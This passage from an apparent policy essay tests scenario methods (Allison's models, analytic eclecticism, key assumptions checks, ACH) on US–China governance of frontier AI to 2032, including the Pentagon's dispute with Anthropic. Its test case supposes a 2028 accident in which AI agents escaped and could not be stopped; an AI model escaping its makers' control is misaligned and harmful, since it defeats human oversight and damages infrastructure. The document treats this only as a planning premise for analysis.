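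Linstone lists the Exxon Valdez as one application. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. A technical study of that risk might compare single and double hulls and estimate how often tankers run aground. A planner with only those statistics would have missed an organisational factor, that the oil companies' joint response team had its main barge out of service, and a personal one, that the captain had left the bridge to a tired third mate.

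Linstone's advice on using the perspectives is mostly a warning against formulas. Analysts can rarely cover every perspective, so they must use judgement to choose among them, and there is no correct way to weight them. The organisational and personal perspectives are specific to each case and need methods such as one-on-one interviews. The decision-maker must combine the perspectives, much as a jury combines the testimony of witnesses. Linstone also says that the technical perspective usually dominates planning, while the other two usually dominate decisions and action. AI scenarios are planning documents, so the technical perspective probably dominates them too. The RAND team suspected that its eight scenarios of 2025 leaned towards technical factors.

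Linstone reports that the approach has succeeded in many fields. He also thinks that replication and validation mean little in this setting, so his claim of success is hard to check.

### The Pentagon, the White House and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military work as a supply chain risk, and also obtained safety commitments from the company.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The following dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on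 the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The government defended the decision in court, and an appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Four days later, President Trump joined in signing voluntary commitments on AI made by companies including Anthropic.

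Model I explains this fairly well. The government may want both to decide for itself how it uses AI and to have developers be careful. A supplier that insists on limits to military use gets in the way of the first aim, while safety commitments help with the second. The designation need not mean that officials regard Anthropic as an enemy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes a petition in which the company complained that the ruling lets the government act without any evidence of hostility. If so, much of the apparent contradiction disappears.

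On a Model II account, nobody had to reconcile the two policies, because each part of the government did what it already knew how to do. When the Pentagon has trouble with a supplier, it can stop buying, in this case under a 2018 procurement security law. Government lawyers defend agencies that companies sue. The White House gathers company leaders and collects promises, as it did with AI developers in 2023. But Anthropic argues in its petition that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the law requires. If that is right, the Pentagon departed from its own routine at an important moment, which fits the Model II account badly.

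The skipped step fits Model III better. Hegseth had delivered an ultimatum in person, and once Anthropic refused, his reputation was at stake. White House officials who wanted the company's cooperation might have preferred to leave the dispute to the courts rather than use up influence overruling him. This is a guess that only the people involved could confirm. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for both President Trump and the Pentagon, with no sign of a quarrel between them.

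Better evidence could distinguish between the three accounts. A memo in which one official weighed both policies together would support Model I. Model II would look stronger if the White House negotiators had never discussed the designation, and Model III would look stronger if they had fought the Pentagon over it and lost. Without such evidence, the simplest account seems adequate, and an analyst should hesitate to blame infighting whenever a policy looks inconsistent.

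### The test case in nine pairings

The test case applies three models to each of two governments. This takes six accounts, which form nine pairings of one account for each government. An analyst who treats both governments as single decision-makers covers one of the nine. The results below illustrate the method and are not findings.

Allison developed the models mainly by studying the US government, so they may not fit China's. Some evidence suggests they apply elsewhere. Kessler compared the US-led landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961 with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and found that much the same factors mattered in both, despite very different political systems. Organisations structured each decision, and the top leader dominated the final choice. But these are only two cases, and neither involved China.

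If Washington is treated as a single chooser, it wants to keep its narrow lead and avoid another accident like the one in 2028, so it offers Beijing a ceiling on the size of computing clusters, as in the realist optimist's account. If it is treated as a set of organisations, each agency does what it already does. The Commerce Department tightens export controls, the Pentagon rewrites its contracts, and the cybersecurity agency issues guidance on agents. None of them has a procedure for limiting what a developer trains, so nobody limits it. If Washington is treated as a set of rival officials, defence officials want to run the laboratories, while the developers' allies want to leave them alone. If the accident strengthens the defence side, the two sides compromise on a form of national control that hardly anyone asked for, in which the companies stay in private hands but officials placed inside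 them can stop a training run.

Treated as a single chooser, Beijing accepts the ceiling because it might stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Treated as a set of organisations, it extends the registration that China's internet regulator already requires for public chatbots. The new rule covers agents sold to the public but not training runs or military systems. Treated as a set of rival officials, Beijing responds differently again: a security official uses the accident to take charge of the laboratories, and rivals wait for that official to fail. There is a precedent in Allison's account of the Soviet leadership, where every reorganisation also redistributed power among the leaders.

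| | Beijing as one chooser | Beijing as organisations | Beijing as rival officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington as one chooser** | US–China bargain on cluster size | Ceiling on paper (new): Chinese ministries link several permitted clusters for one training run | Personal deal (new): the ceiling lasts only as long as its sponsor in Beijing |
| **Washington as organisations** | Ceiling on paper (new): the Pentagon links several permitted clusters | Patchwork (new): agencies limit products, and nobody limits training | Lopsided control (new): only Beijing commands its laboratories |
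| **Washington as rival officials** | Personal deal (new): the ceiling lasts only as long as its sponsors in Washington | Lopsided control (new): only Washington commands its laboratories | National control of laboratories in both countries |

Separate accounts of the two governments do not fully explain a pairing, because each government's behaviour affects the other's. For example, a Chinese offer to accept a ceiling strengthens the officials in Washington who want one, which is why that pairing ends in a deal.

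National control appears for the first time, along with four outcomes that were not on the starting list. Some of the four resemble outcomes already on it. In terms of what binds developers in practice, a ceiling on paper is close to an open race, and a personal deal is a US–China bargain until its sponsor loses power. They still deserve their own entries because anyone who read only the announcement would record a success. If each government is treated as a single decision-maker, the two will carry out a deal they sign if it serves them. Under Models II and III, the deal can fail even when both leaders want it to work.

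Model II can also remove outcomes. Allison warned that organisations rarely carry out unfamiliar work as its designers intended. A treaty with an inspecting agency needs inspectors who can tell what a cluster is training, and under the third driver nobody can yet do that. If no government has begun training them by 2029, an analyst using Model II would probably drop the treaty from the list for 2032.

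However, the model is looser than this suggests, because an analyst can use it to explain either slow or rapid change. Allison held that organisations change slowly except after a major crisis, when outsiders demand reform and replace key staff. The 2028 accident could be such a crisis, and Washington might then create a powerful new agency within a year.

### Do the models hold together?

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, credit Allison with showing a generation of scholars how to compare explanations, but criticise all three of his models. They argue that he did not test Model I fairly, because his rational state faces no uncertainty, hardly considers the long term and does not work out how its opponent will respond.

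A fuller version of Model I can account for behaviour that looks confused from outside. In one of Bendor and Hammond's examples, the United States chooses between close and casual inspection of Cuba while the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. Close inspection scores 1 for the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none. Casual inspection scores −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. Let *q* be the probability that the Soviets install missiles. Close inspection is then worth *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, and casual inspection −*q* + 2(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* = 3/5. At any other value the United States would settle on one policy, and the Soviets would then want to change theirs. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, both sides act partly at random. An observer who saw the inspections tighten and relax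 might attribute the changes to rival agencies, even though a single decision-maker was varying them to stay unpredictable.

Bendor and Hammond dispute Model II's claim that simple routines make behaviour predictable. They argue that a fixed and simple rule can still produce erratic results. Suppose each decision depends only on the last one, by the rule *x*ₜ₊₁ = 3.7*x*ₜ(1 − *x*ₜ). Starting from 0.4, the next values are about 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the series never settles down. Bendor and Hammond do not suggest that any agency follows this equation.

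They also find it hard to tell Models II and III apart, since both seem to involve many actors with conflicting goals and limited powers of reasoning. Allison, for example, uses the Air Force's mistaken estimate to explain the blockade under both models. They think Model III includes so many influences that it excludes almost nothing. They also ask why a president would bargain with officials he can dismiss. He may have to if those officials have allies in Congress or know things he doesn't, but during the missile crisis Kennedy seems to have got the option that he and his closest advisers preferred. The same objection weakens the Model III account of the Anthropic case, since President Trump could have told Hegseth to withdraw the designation.

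The historian Barton Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that the 1999 edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. In an example Kessler gives, the revised book uses the same exchange as evidence under both Model I and Model III. Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing about the missiles, and the president agreed.

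Allison conceded in 1968 that, for clarity, he had sharpened the differences between the models and understated their overlap. He and Zelikow later softened Model III's best-known claim, that where officials stand on an issue depends on where they sit in the government, by explaining that "depends on" meant "is substantially affected by". Kessler cites the political scientist David Welch, who argued that Models II and III describe different constraints on rational choice and should stay separate. Welch seems right, because routine limits what a government can do, while bargaining limits what its members can agree on. For example, a new president can replace the officials in a week but would need years to build a corps of inspectors.

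Overlap between the models does little harm if someone only wants a longer list of futures. It matters more if they count the nine pairings as nine separate results, because the table contains only six distinct outcomes.

### Using the models before the records exist

Allison designed the models to explain past events, for which an analyst can read memoirs and question participants. At the end of the 1968 paper, he applied them to the future by asking when North Vietnam would surrender. Model I implied that it would surrender once the costs of the war exceeded the benefits. Model II implied a later date, because armies tend to give their leaders overly optimistic reports. Model III implied that surrender would come when power in Hanoi shifted to people who already thought the war futile. Allison cautioned that precise predictions from Models II and III would need far more information about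 North Vietnam than was public.

North Vietnam never surrendered. American troops left in 1973, and the North won the war two years later. All three predictions took the same mistaken assumption from the question. Model III arguably describes the United States better, since many officials there had doubted the war for years and the withdrawal followed a change of president. Allison remarked that the models obviously applied to other governments too, but left applying them to the reader.

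The information for 2032 does not exist yet, even in secret. This is less of a problem for Model II, because agencies, budgets and legal powers change slowly and many of them are public. Anyone can look up which US department controls chip exports today. But much less is public about China's military and security services, and small changes can add up over six years even without a crisis.

A more basic problem with Model III is that nobody knows who the officials will be. The United States will elect a president in 2028, and China's Communist Party is due to hold congresses in 2027 and 2032. Allison thought that a person's job often predicts their views, especially on budgets, but McNamara, who ran the Pentagon, began the missile crisis by arguing that the missiles in Cuba made little military difference. A scenario writer who invents a hawkish adviser and a cautious one can reach any outcome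 by deciding which one wins.

Such accounts are more honest when written as conditionals, such as "If the next defence secretary distrusts the developers and has the president's confidence, there will probably be officials inside the laboratories." Readers can then check whether the condition holds when the new president makes appointments in early 2029, three years before the scenario is set.

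## Can causes from several theories be combined in one scenario?

Every account of the test case so far explains each government with a single theory. Washington is treated as a frightened great power, a set of agencies following routines, or a group of quarrelling officials. A real government could easily be all three in the same month. *Analytic Eclecticism in the Study of World Politics* (Sil and Katzenstein, 2010) defends analytic eclecticism, which means combining causes from rival theories to explain a particular problem.

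Sil and Katzenstein call analytic eclecticism a stance rather than a method, and they identify it by three features. First, it is pragmatic. Scholars look for arguments that could inform policy and set aside philosophical disputes that may never end. Second, it addresses broad problems, closer to those officials face than to the narrow puzzles studied within each school. Third, its causal explanations combine mechanisms that scholars usually study separately.

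An eclectic account combines links from different theories in one causal chain. Running theories side by side instead keeps each theory's chain whole and lets the reader compare the endings. Eclecticism also differs from merging the theories into one grand theory. Sil and Katzenstein think a merger would require most scholars to give up their founding assumptions and agree on new ones, and that without such agreement one theory tends to absorb the rest. Eclectics leave the theories intact and rely on them for mechanisms.

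Sil and Katzenstein's discussion of protest movements shows why a scenario can combine causes from several theories without contradiction. Some theories explain why individuals become angry enough to take risks, others why a state becomes vulnerable to revolt, and others how a movement keeps going. Scholars long presented these theories as competitors, although each answers a different question about the same process. Theories are fairly easy to combine when they explain different stages or different actors, but much harder when they give different answers to the same question.

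Few scholars combine theories. Jeffrey Checkel's chapter in Carlsnaes, Risse and Simmons's *Handbook of International Relations* cites a count of 2,806 articles from 12 leading journals between 1980 and 2007. Only 163, or 6%, combined theories, while the great majority tested them against one another.

### Jervis on peace among the leading powers

One of Sil and Katzenstein's model studies is Robert Jervis's *American Foreign Policy in a New Era* (2005). Jervis wanted to explain why the most powerful developed states no longer even had official plans for war among themselves, though many had fought one another for centuries. Constructivists credit a norm against violence and a shared identity among capitalist democracies. Liberals credit democracy, trade and membership of the same international organisations. Realists point to a common enemy, American dominance and nuclear weapons.

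Jervis thought none of these explanations was enough, and built one from parts of all three. In his account, leaders believe conquest is difficult and unnecessary, and they know how much damage a war would do, especially a nuclear one. The spread of democracy has also weakened militarism and nationalism and brought the countries' values closer together.

These causes affect one another. As prosperity came to depend less on territory, states had less to gain from conquest. A realist cause also had a constructivist effect. A realist would explain the Cold War alliance by the Soviet threat, but through the alliance its members learned to treat one another as partners, and they continued to do so after the threat ended.

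In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to the presidency, declined to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. This strain fits Jervis's explanation, because he had warned that American unilateralism was eroding trust among these states. But when peace has several causes, it is hard to say how far any one of them can weaken before peace is in danger.

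Sil and Katzenstein say they did not assess whether Jervis and the other authors they discuss are right. Haas (2010), in *Beyond Paradigms and Research Programs?*, introduced a symposium that included two scholars whom Sil and Katzenstein had singled out for praise, and remarked that these two may not have seen themselves as working in the eclectic tradition. The examples therefore show that people can combine theories, but they are weak evidence that someone who sets out to do so will explain more.

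### CNAS on China and AGI

*Superpowers and AGI*, the August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, takes a similar approach to AI. It looks at China's pursuit of AGI through four lenses, which are interpretations of what is happening inside China rather than theories of world politics. CNAS concludes that a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four may fit best. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never.

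Other analysts take clearer positions. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as inseparable parts of China's strategy. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. A mix could reconcile the two views if, for example, some ministries want AGI while others care mainly about factories. But if both are claims about what China's top leaders want most, at least one is wrong, and calling China's approach a mix would hide the disagreement.

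CNAS also proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Realists would probably look first at the military mechanism, liberals at growth, and constructivists at information. None of the three theories has a standard account of a country losing control of its own AI systems. CNAS adds that to gain power from AGI, a country would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable.

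CNAS's advice also mixes theories. It wants Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, and also to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. An author committed to one theory might have struggled to recommend both. CNAS expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and tells policymakers to manage it instead of choosing a side. Preparing for theft could also weaken the diplomacy, since Chinese officials who learned of the plan would probably say less through those channels.

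US chip policy is an example of causes from different theories combining in a real decision. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, as a realist would expect of a leading power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a report by WIRED, traces key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. Realism can explain why the idea appealed to Washington, and this network of people may explain why it became policy when it did.

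### Six mechanisms in the test case

Sil and Katzenstein give no procedure for building an eclectic story, so the steps below borrow from morphological analysis, a futures technique in which analysts check every pair of conditions for consistency. The six mechanisms come from the earlier accounts of the test case. A mechanism is "on" if it is strong enough by 2032 to affect who sets limits on frontier AI, and "off" otherwise. The results illustrate the technique and are not findings.

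| Mechanism | Taken from | What happens when it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Realism | Each government, unable to see what the other is training, assumes the worst and urges its developers on |
| Demand | Liberalism | Firms and insurers that lost money in the 2028 accident press for common rules |
| Verification | Liberalism | The two governments learn to check each other's training runs, and do so |
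| Stigma | Constructivism | Engineers in both countries treat releasing an agent that nobody can stop as a disgrace |
| Routine | Allison's Model II | Agencies extend their existing rules for products, and nobody gains authority over training |
| Takeover | Allison's Model III | Security officials win the power to stop training runs inside the laboratories |

Six mechanisms that can each be on or off have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. They also form (6 × 5) / 2 = 15 pairs. For each pair, the analyst asks whether both can be on at once and, if so, how they affect each other.

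| | Demand | Verification | Stigma | Routine | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear** | Oppose | Exclude | Oppose | Little effect | Reinforce |
| **Demand** | | Reinforce | Reinforce | Reinforce | Oppose |
| **Verification** | | | Reinforce | Exclude | Could go either way |
| **Stigma** | | | | Little effect | Could go either way |
| **Routine** | | | | | Exclude |

Three pairs of causes cannot be combined in one scenario. Fear, as defined here, comes from being unable to see what the rival is training, so verification removes it. Routine is incompatible with takeover because it leaves nobody with authority over training, while takeover gives that authority to security officials. Routine is also incompatible with verification, since somebody must have the authority to open a training run to foreign inspectors.

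Each exclusion alone removes 16 combinations, since the other four mechanisms can be on or off in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Some combinations fall under more than one exclusion, so the three together remove 32 and leave 32.

These removals depend on the definitions. A realist might object that seeing a rival's lead clearly is more frightening than guessing at it. Anyone who agrees must allow fear and verification to occur together, which restores eight combinations. Surprising combinations should stay if they are consistent. A liberal might argue that governments will never learn to verify training runs unless firms demand common rules, which would remove four of the remaining 32 combinations. But a realist optimist thinks governments have their own reasons to want verification. Removing those four would therefore treat a prior belief about what is likely as a test of consistency, much as CFG did when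 it ruled out an escalating race without automated AI research.

Demand and stigma exclude nothing. The 32 remaining combinations therefore consist of eight patterns of the other four mechanisms, each in four versions.

| On, apart from demand and stigma | Outcome in 2032 | A change that demand or stigma can make |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open race | With stigma, rules set by firms |
| Fear | Open race | With stigma, a race with a shared taboo (new) |
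| Routine | Patchwork of product rules | With demand, the two countries' product rules converge |
| Fear and routine | Patchwork, while governments speed up training | With demand, product rules converge but training stays unlimited |
| Takeover | National control of laboratories | With stigma, both governments forbid the same kind of agent |
| Fear and takeover | National control, used to race | With stigma, a race with a shared taboo (new) |
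| Verification | US–China bargain | With demand, a treaty with an inspecting agency |
| Verification and takeover | National control that each side inspects (new) | With demand, a wider treaty that each government carries out by direct command |

Turning on fear, demand, stigma and takeover together gives this scenario. After the 2028 accident, engineers from both countries compare notes on how the agents escaped. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* reports that unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts have continued quietly despite the political tension and cover loss of control, so the engineers already have a place to talk. In 2029 the engineers agree that nobody should release an agent that its makers cannot stop. Insurers, still paying claims from the accident, refuse to cover anyone who does.

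Meanwhile, neither government can see what the other is training, and each fears the worst. Security officials in both capitals use that fear, and the memory of the accident, to place their own people in the laboratories. The officials want speed, but they keep the engineers' rule because an escaped agent could do as much damage at home as abroad. By 2032 both countries are racing to develop AI under state command, and both forbid the same kind of agent, although they have signed no agreement.

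The order of events matters. If the officials had arrived before the engineers agreed, they would probably have cut off contact with the other country, and the shared rule would never have formed. Four mechanisms can start in 24 orders, and the tables don't account for order at all. Checking pairs also misses problems that arise only among three mechanisms. Any two of fear, stigma and takeover can coexist fairly easily, but all three together give frightened officials both a motive and the power to silence the engineers.

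The US-led bloc, the two rival blocs and limits imposed by force no longer appear among the outcomes, because none of the six mechanisms involves allies or an attack. The choice of mechanisms removed these outcomes before anyone checked a pair. There are 924 ways to choose six mechanisms from a pool of 12.

### Incompatible assumptions

Some critics think a scenario that combines causes from several theories cannot be coherent. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend and others argued that rival theories can be incommensurable, meaning that their terms depend on different assumptions and are not interchangeable. Realists usually treat hostility between two great powers as a product of their situation, while constructivists think contact can change it. A scenario that uses both fear and stigma therefore seems to assume both that hostility is fixed and that it can change.

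Sil and Katzenstein accept that this is a danger but think careful translation can deal with it. They cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's reply that if the thesis were true, nobody could translate a foreign language, or even an earlier stage of their own. They add that theories have to refer to observable things once they address a practical question, so an analyst can use those things to compare and combine them. In the test case, "fear" becomes officials ordering developers to speed up and "stigma" becomes engineers refusing to release an agent, and both can happen in the same country.

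This reply works well for the scenario above, largely because different people feel the fear and the shame. It would be less convincing if the plot needed one official to see China as both a permanent enemy and a possible friend. Checkel's chapter in the handbook by Carlsnaes and colleagues also suggests that scholars have mostly attempted the easier combinations. They have combined rational-choice theory with the kind of constructivism that shares its view of science, and have left out interpretive approaches, which don't share that view.

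### Too many causes

A scenario with many causes is also hard to refute, because when one cause fails, the scenario's author can credit the others. Checkel names "over-determined outcomes" among the weaknesses of this kind of work, along with lists of mechanisms that never produce broader knowledge. Sil and Katzenstein's definition of a mechanism makes the problem worse because it covers individual choices, networks, institutions, single events and shared ideas, even if they never recur or cannot be observed. One event can also fit several mechanisms, as the AI incident channel of September 2026 did.

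Sil and Katzenstein reply that eclectics don't need to include every imaginable cause, because research within each tradition has already identified many of the factors most likely to matter. They also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts who blend several approaches tend to forecast better than those who rely on one big idea. This finding is a reason to combine theories, but it doesn't make any particular mixed scenario more likely.

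An author can test whether each mechanism is needed by removing one at a time and checking whether the ending changes. Without stigma, the scenario has no shared rule. Without takeover, private firms run the race, and without fear, there is no government-driven race. Removing demand eliminates the insurers but leaves the ending the same. Demand adds detail but doesn't affect who sets the limits, so the author should cut it.

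The remaining mechanisms need indicators with dates. For this scenario to hold, engineers in both countries would have to publish the same rule by the end of 2029, before either government puts officials in its laboratories. If the officials come first, the scenario has failed, even if the race continues. The conclusion that China's approach mixes all the lenses also needs dated indicators, because otherwise almost anything China did next would fit it.

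Extra detail can also make a scenario seem more likely while making it less likely. If each of the six mechanisms had an independent 70% chance of turning out as the scenario requires, the chance that all six would do so is only 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%. The mechanisms are not independent, but even so, a scenario can never be more likely than its least likely part.

### Beyond the three paradigms

Jervis drew on realism, liberalism and constructivism, and many eclectic scholars use only these three. *Sharpening the Tools of Foresight Analysis and Scenario Planning* (2026), an article in the journal *Alternatives*, proposes to improve scenario work by engaging with critical security studies. Scholars in this field study who has the power to call something a threat, whose safety counts, and what governments can then justify. Securitisation theorists, for example, examine how officials take an issue out of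 ordinary politics by presenting it as a matter of survival. GPPi (2025), a Berlin think tank, describes critical approaches to futures work in peacebuilding that stress underlying biases and the need for more non-Western and local knowledge.

The test case has the bias that these critics describe. The 2028 accident harms several countries, yet the scenarios are almost entirely about Washington and Beijing. Suppose the worst damage was to power grids in Kenya and Brazil. If the two great powers treat the accident as a national security matter, the evidence becomes secret and a takeover of the laboratories becomes more likely. If governments treat it as harm to the public, the victims can sue. Courts in the damaged countries could then award compensation and bar developers from their markets until the developers change how they build agents. These court-imposed limits would be another outcome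 that none of the three paradigms produced.

Adding securitisation as a seventh mechanism raises the number of combinations to 128 and the number of pairs to 21. Marxists could argue for an eighth based on who owns the clusters, and feminist and postcolonial scholars could argue for more. No theory provides a natural stopping point, so a workable rule is to add a mechanism only if it brings in an actor or an outcome that the list lacks, as securitisation does.

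Many critical scholars would not be satisfied with this, because their objection also applies to the people who write scenarios. Publishing a story about a threat can persuade people that the threat exists. Transformer describes how key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, as a distinct set of ideas spread through US policy circles. A scenario in which fear drives two governments to race could give officials in both another reason to be afraid, and the tables above don't cover that effect. The scenario's author could at least publish it alongside a version in which neither government treats the accident as a security matter.

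## Which intelligence techniques bring hidden assumptions into view, and do they work?

In the eclectic version of the test case, the choice of mechanisms ruled out several outcomes from the start. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, because analysts' expectations about a foreign government affect which possibilities they consider. One remedy is the structured analytic technique, a step-by-step procedure in which analysts write down their reasoning so that colleagues can check it.

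Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, did much to develop these techniques, and *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes his work as still widely influential. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer warned that conclusions may come from assumptions rather than evidence. He thought the most critical assumptions concern what is in another country's national interest and how things are usually done there, which are in effect priors about international relations.

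Agencies adopted the techniques widely after the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. According to *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that evaluates 12 of them, a 2004 US law requires analysts to use them. But in the dissertation's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, one in three said they never used the techniques.

### Checking key assumptions

A key assumptions check lists what must be true for a judgement to hold. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND review, describes a CIA paper that used one to challenge a widely shared view. The CIA analysts identified four assumptions behind that view. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted missing information, and asked what would follow if the assumption was wrong. They also looked for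 signs that it had once been right but no longer was. An appendix recorded their confidence in each assumption, including any dissent, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

The judgement to check in the test case is that developers are in an open race in 2032, with no outside limits on them. The results of this exercise and the next two illustrate the techniques and are not findings.

| What must be true | Where the assumption comes from | Outcome to consider if it is false |
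|---|---|---|
| A lead of some months can become decisive | Realist pessimism | US–China bargain |
| Governments still cannot check training runs in 2032 | The third driver, extended into the future | Treaty with an inspecting agency |
| Each government fears its rival's lead more than another accident | Realist pessimism | US–China bargain |
| Governments leave the laboratories in private hands | The treatment of each state as a single actor | National control of laboratories |
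| Insurers, courts and the developers themselves cannot impose limits | Realism's choice of actors | Rules set by firms, or by courts in the damaged countries |
| Neither government attacks the other's clusters | No theory; the author overlooked it | Limits imposed by force |

The second assumption is the easiest to miss because it looks like one of the fixed drivers, but it is a prediction that the driver will still hold in 2032. The check shows which belief an author would have to give up to reach each alternative, though it adds no outcome that earlier methods had missed.

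However, people can list only the assumptions they notice. A group of realists might find the third assumption too obvious to write down. A list is also of little use if nobody follows it up. Artner and colleagues found that many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, opened with key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. An author who stops after the first column of the table also lists assumptions without exploring alternatives.

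### Scoring theories against the evidence

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is Heuer's best-known technique. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and discount the rest. Its opening steps come from Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, and later versions have eight steps.

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with the help of analysts who see the problem differently.
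2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Go along each row and rate how consistent that piece of evidence is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is judged the most likely.
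6. Check whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is relative to the others.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

The unusual step is the fifth, in which analysts give supporting evidence no weight. Heuer borrowed the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it.

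The hypotheses in the matrix below are the three paradigms' explanations of how the United States and China behave over AI. The two events from 2026 are real, and the two later ones are invented. A rating of "inconsistent" scores −1, "highly inconsistent" scores −2, and any other rating scores 0.

| Evidence | Realism | Liberalism | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026: the two governments agree on a channel for AI incidents | Consistent (0) | Consistent (0) | Consistent (0) |
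| November 2026: Washington tightens limits on China's access to AI technology | Consistent (0) | Inconsistent (−1) | Neutral (0) |
| 2027: the trade truce lapses and China suspends the channel | Consistent (0) | Highly inconsistent (−2) | Inconsistent (−1) |
| 2029: developers in both countries give up sales rather than release an agent that nobody can stop | Highly inconsistent (−2) | Inconsistent (−1) | Highly consistent (0) |
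| **Total** | **−2** | **−4** | **−1** |

The incident channel drops out at the fourth step because it is consistent with all three paradigms. Probability theory explains why such evidence cannot separate them. By Bayes' rule, an event changes the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave it:

new odds = old odds × P(event if realism is right) / P(event if liberalism is right)

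If the channel had an 80% chance under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however important the event is and however well it fits the theory an author prefers.

But the label "consistent" doesn't show how strongly the evidence favours one theory over another. Suppose liberals had given the channel a 90% chance and realists 60%. Both would call it consistent with their theory, so ACH would score it as zero for both, even though its existence should multiply the odds of liberalism over realism by 1.5.

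Constructivism scores best, partly because it is vague. It implies little about export controls, so it gets a neutral rating there, which doesn't lower its score. A theory that predicted nothing would be neutral in every row and finish with zero, the best possible score. This flaw in the scoring is serious when the hypotheses are theories of world politics, since critics already complain that these theories are too loose. The result is also fragile. If an analyst rated the developers' refusal as inconsistent with realism, rather than highly inconsistent, realism and constructivism would tie at −1.

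ACH also works best when exactly one hypothesis is true, but several paradigms can be true at once. For example, fear could drive the two governments while shame restrains their engineers. Complete causal chains that include the outcome would make better hypotheses because they can exclude one another.

### Generating many scenarios

Multiple scenario generation avoids relying on a single pair of axes. A group picks several drivers, describes two ends for each, and pairs every driver with every other. Each pair forms a two-by-two grid with a short scenario sketch in each corner. *n* drivers give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 grids, so five drivers give 10 grids and 40 sketches. The group then develops the few sketches that seem to deserve the most attention.

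A key assumptions check can be done quickly. NECE's *Anticipating Change* (2016) includes the timetable for a workshop in Zagreb on migration to Europe. Participants had 45 minutes for the check and brainstorming, then 15 minutes to identify four or five drivers before they started on the grids.

International relations scholars have been slow to adopt such methods, according to *Theory-infused and policy-relevant* (Sus and Hadeed, 2020). The paper recommends multiple scenario generation as a complement to the field's usual methods, and argues that scholars can use it to inform policy while remaining rigorous. The project centred on a two-day workshop in Berlin in October 2018 with 21 experts from 12 countries. International relations scholars worked alongside people from international institutions, companies and think tanks, so participants could bring in theory both when they chose drivers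 and when they explained where a pair of drivers would lead.

Theory can also make people take an unwelcome story seriously. OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, describes scenarios as a combination of theory and storytelling. It gives the example of a 2006 workshop in Geneva where scholars presented a scenario in which a financial crisis began in the United States and caused a global recession. Many participants called it impossible, but the crisis happened two years later.

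Sus and Hadeed sorted the suggested drivers with a checklist called STEMPLE+, whose letters stand for subjects such as society, technology, economics and the military. Such a checklist helps a group cover many subjects, but it doesn't ensure a range of theories. A group could find a driver for every letter and still interpret them all as realists would.

The test case needs a further change. Pairing its four drivers gives six grids and 24 sketches, but the drivers are fixed, so only one corner of each grid matches the facts. The other 18 sketches describe different worlds. To hold the facts constant, the axes have to be questions on which the theories disagree. Five such questions come from the earlier accounts:

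- **Lead:** Can a lead of some months become decisive?
- **Checking:** Do governments learn to check each other's training runs?
- **Identity:** Does the 2028 accident soften or harden the way the two countries see each other?
- **Authority:** Do security officials gain the power to stop training runs, or does nobody?
- **Outsiders:** Do the other countries that the accident damaged write their own rules, or follow one of the great powers?

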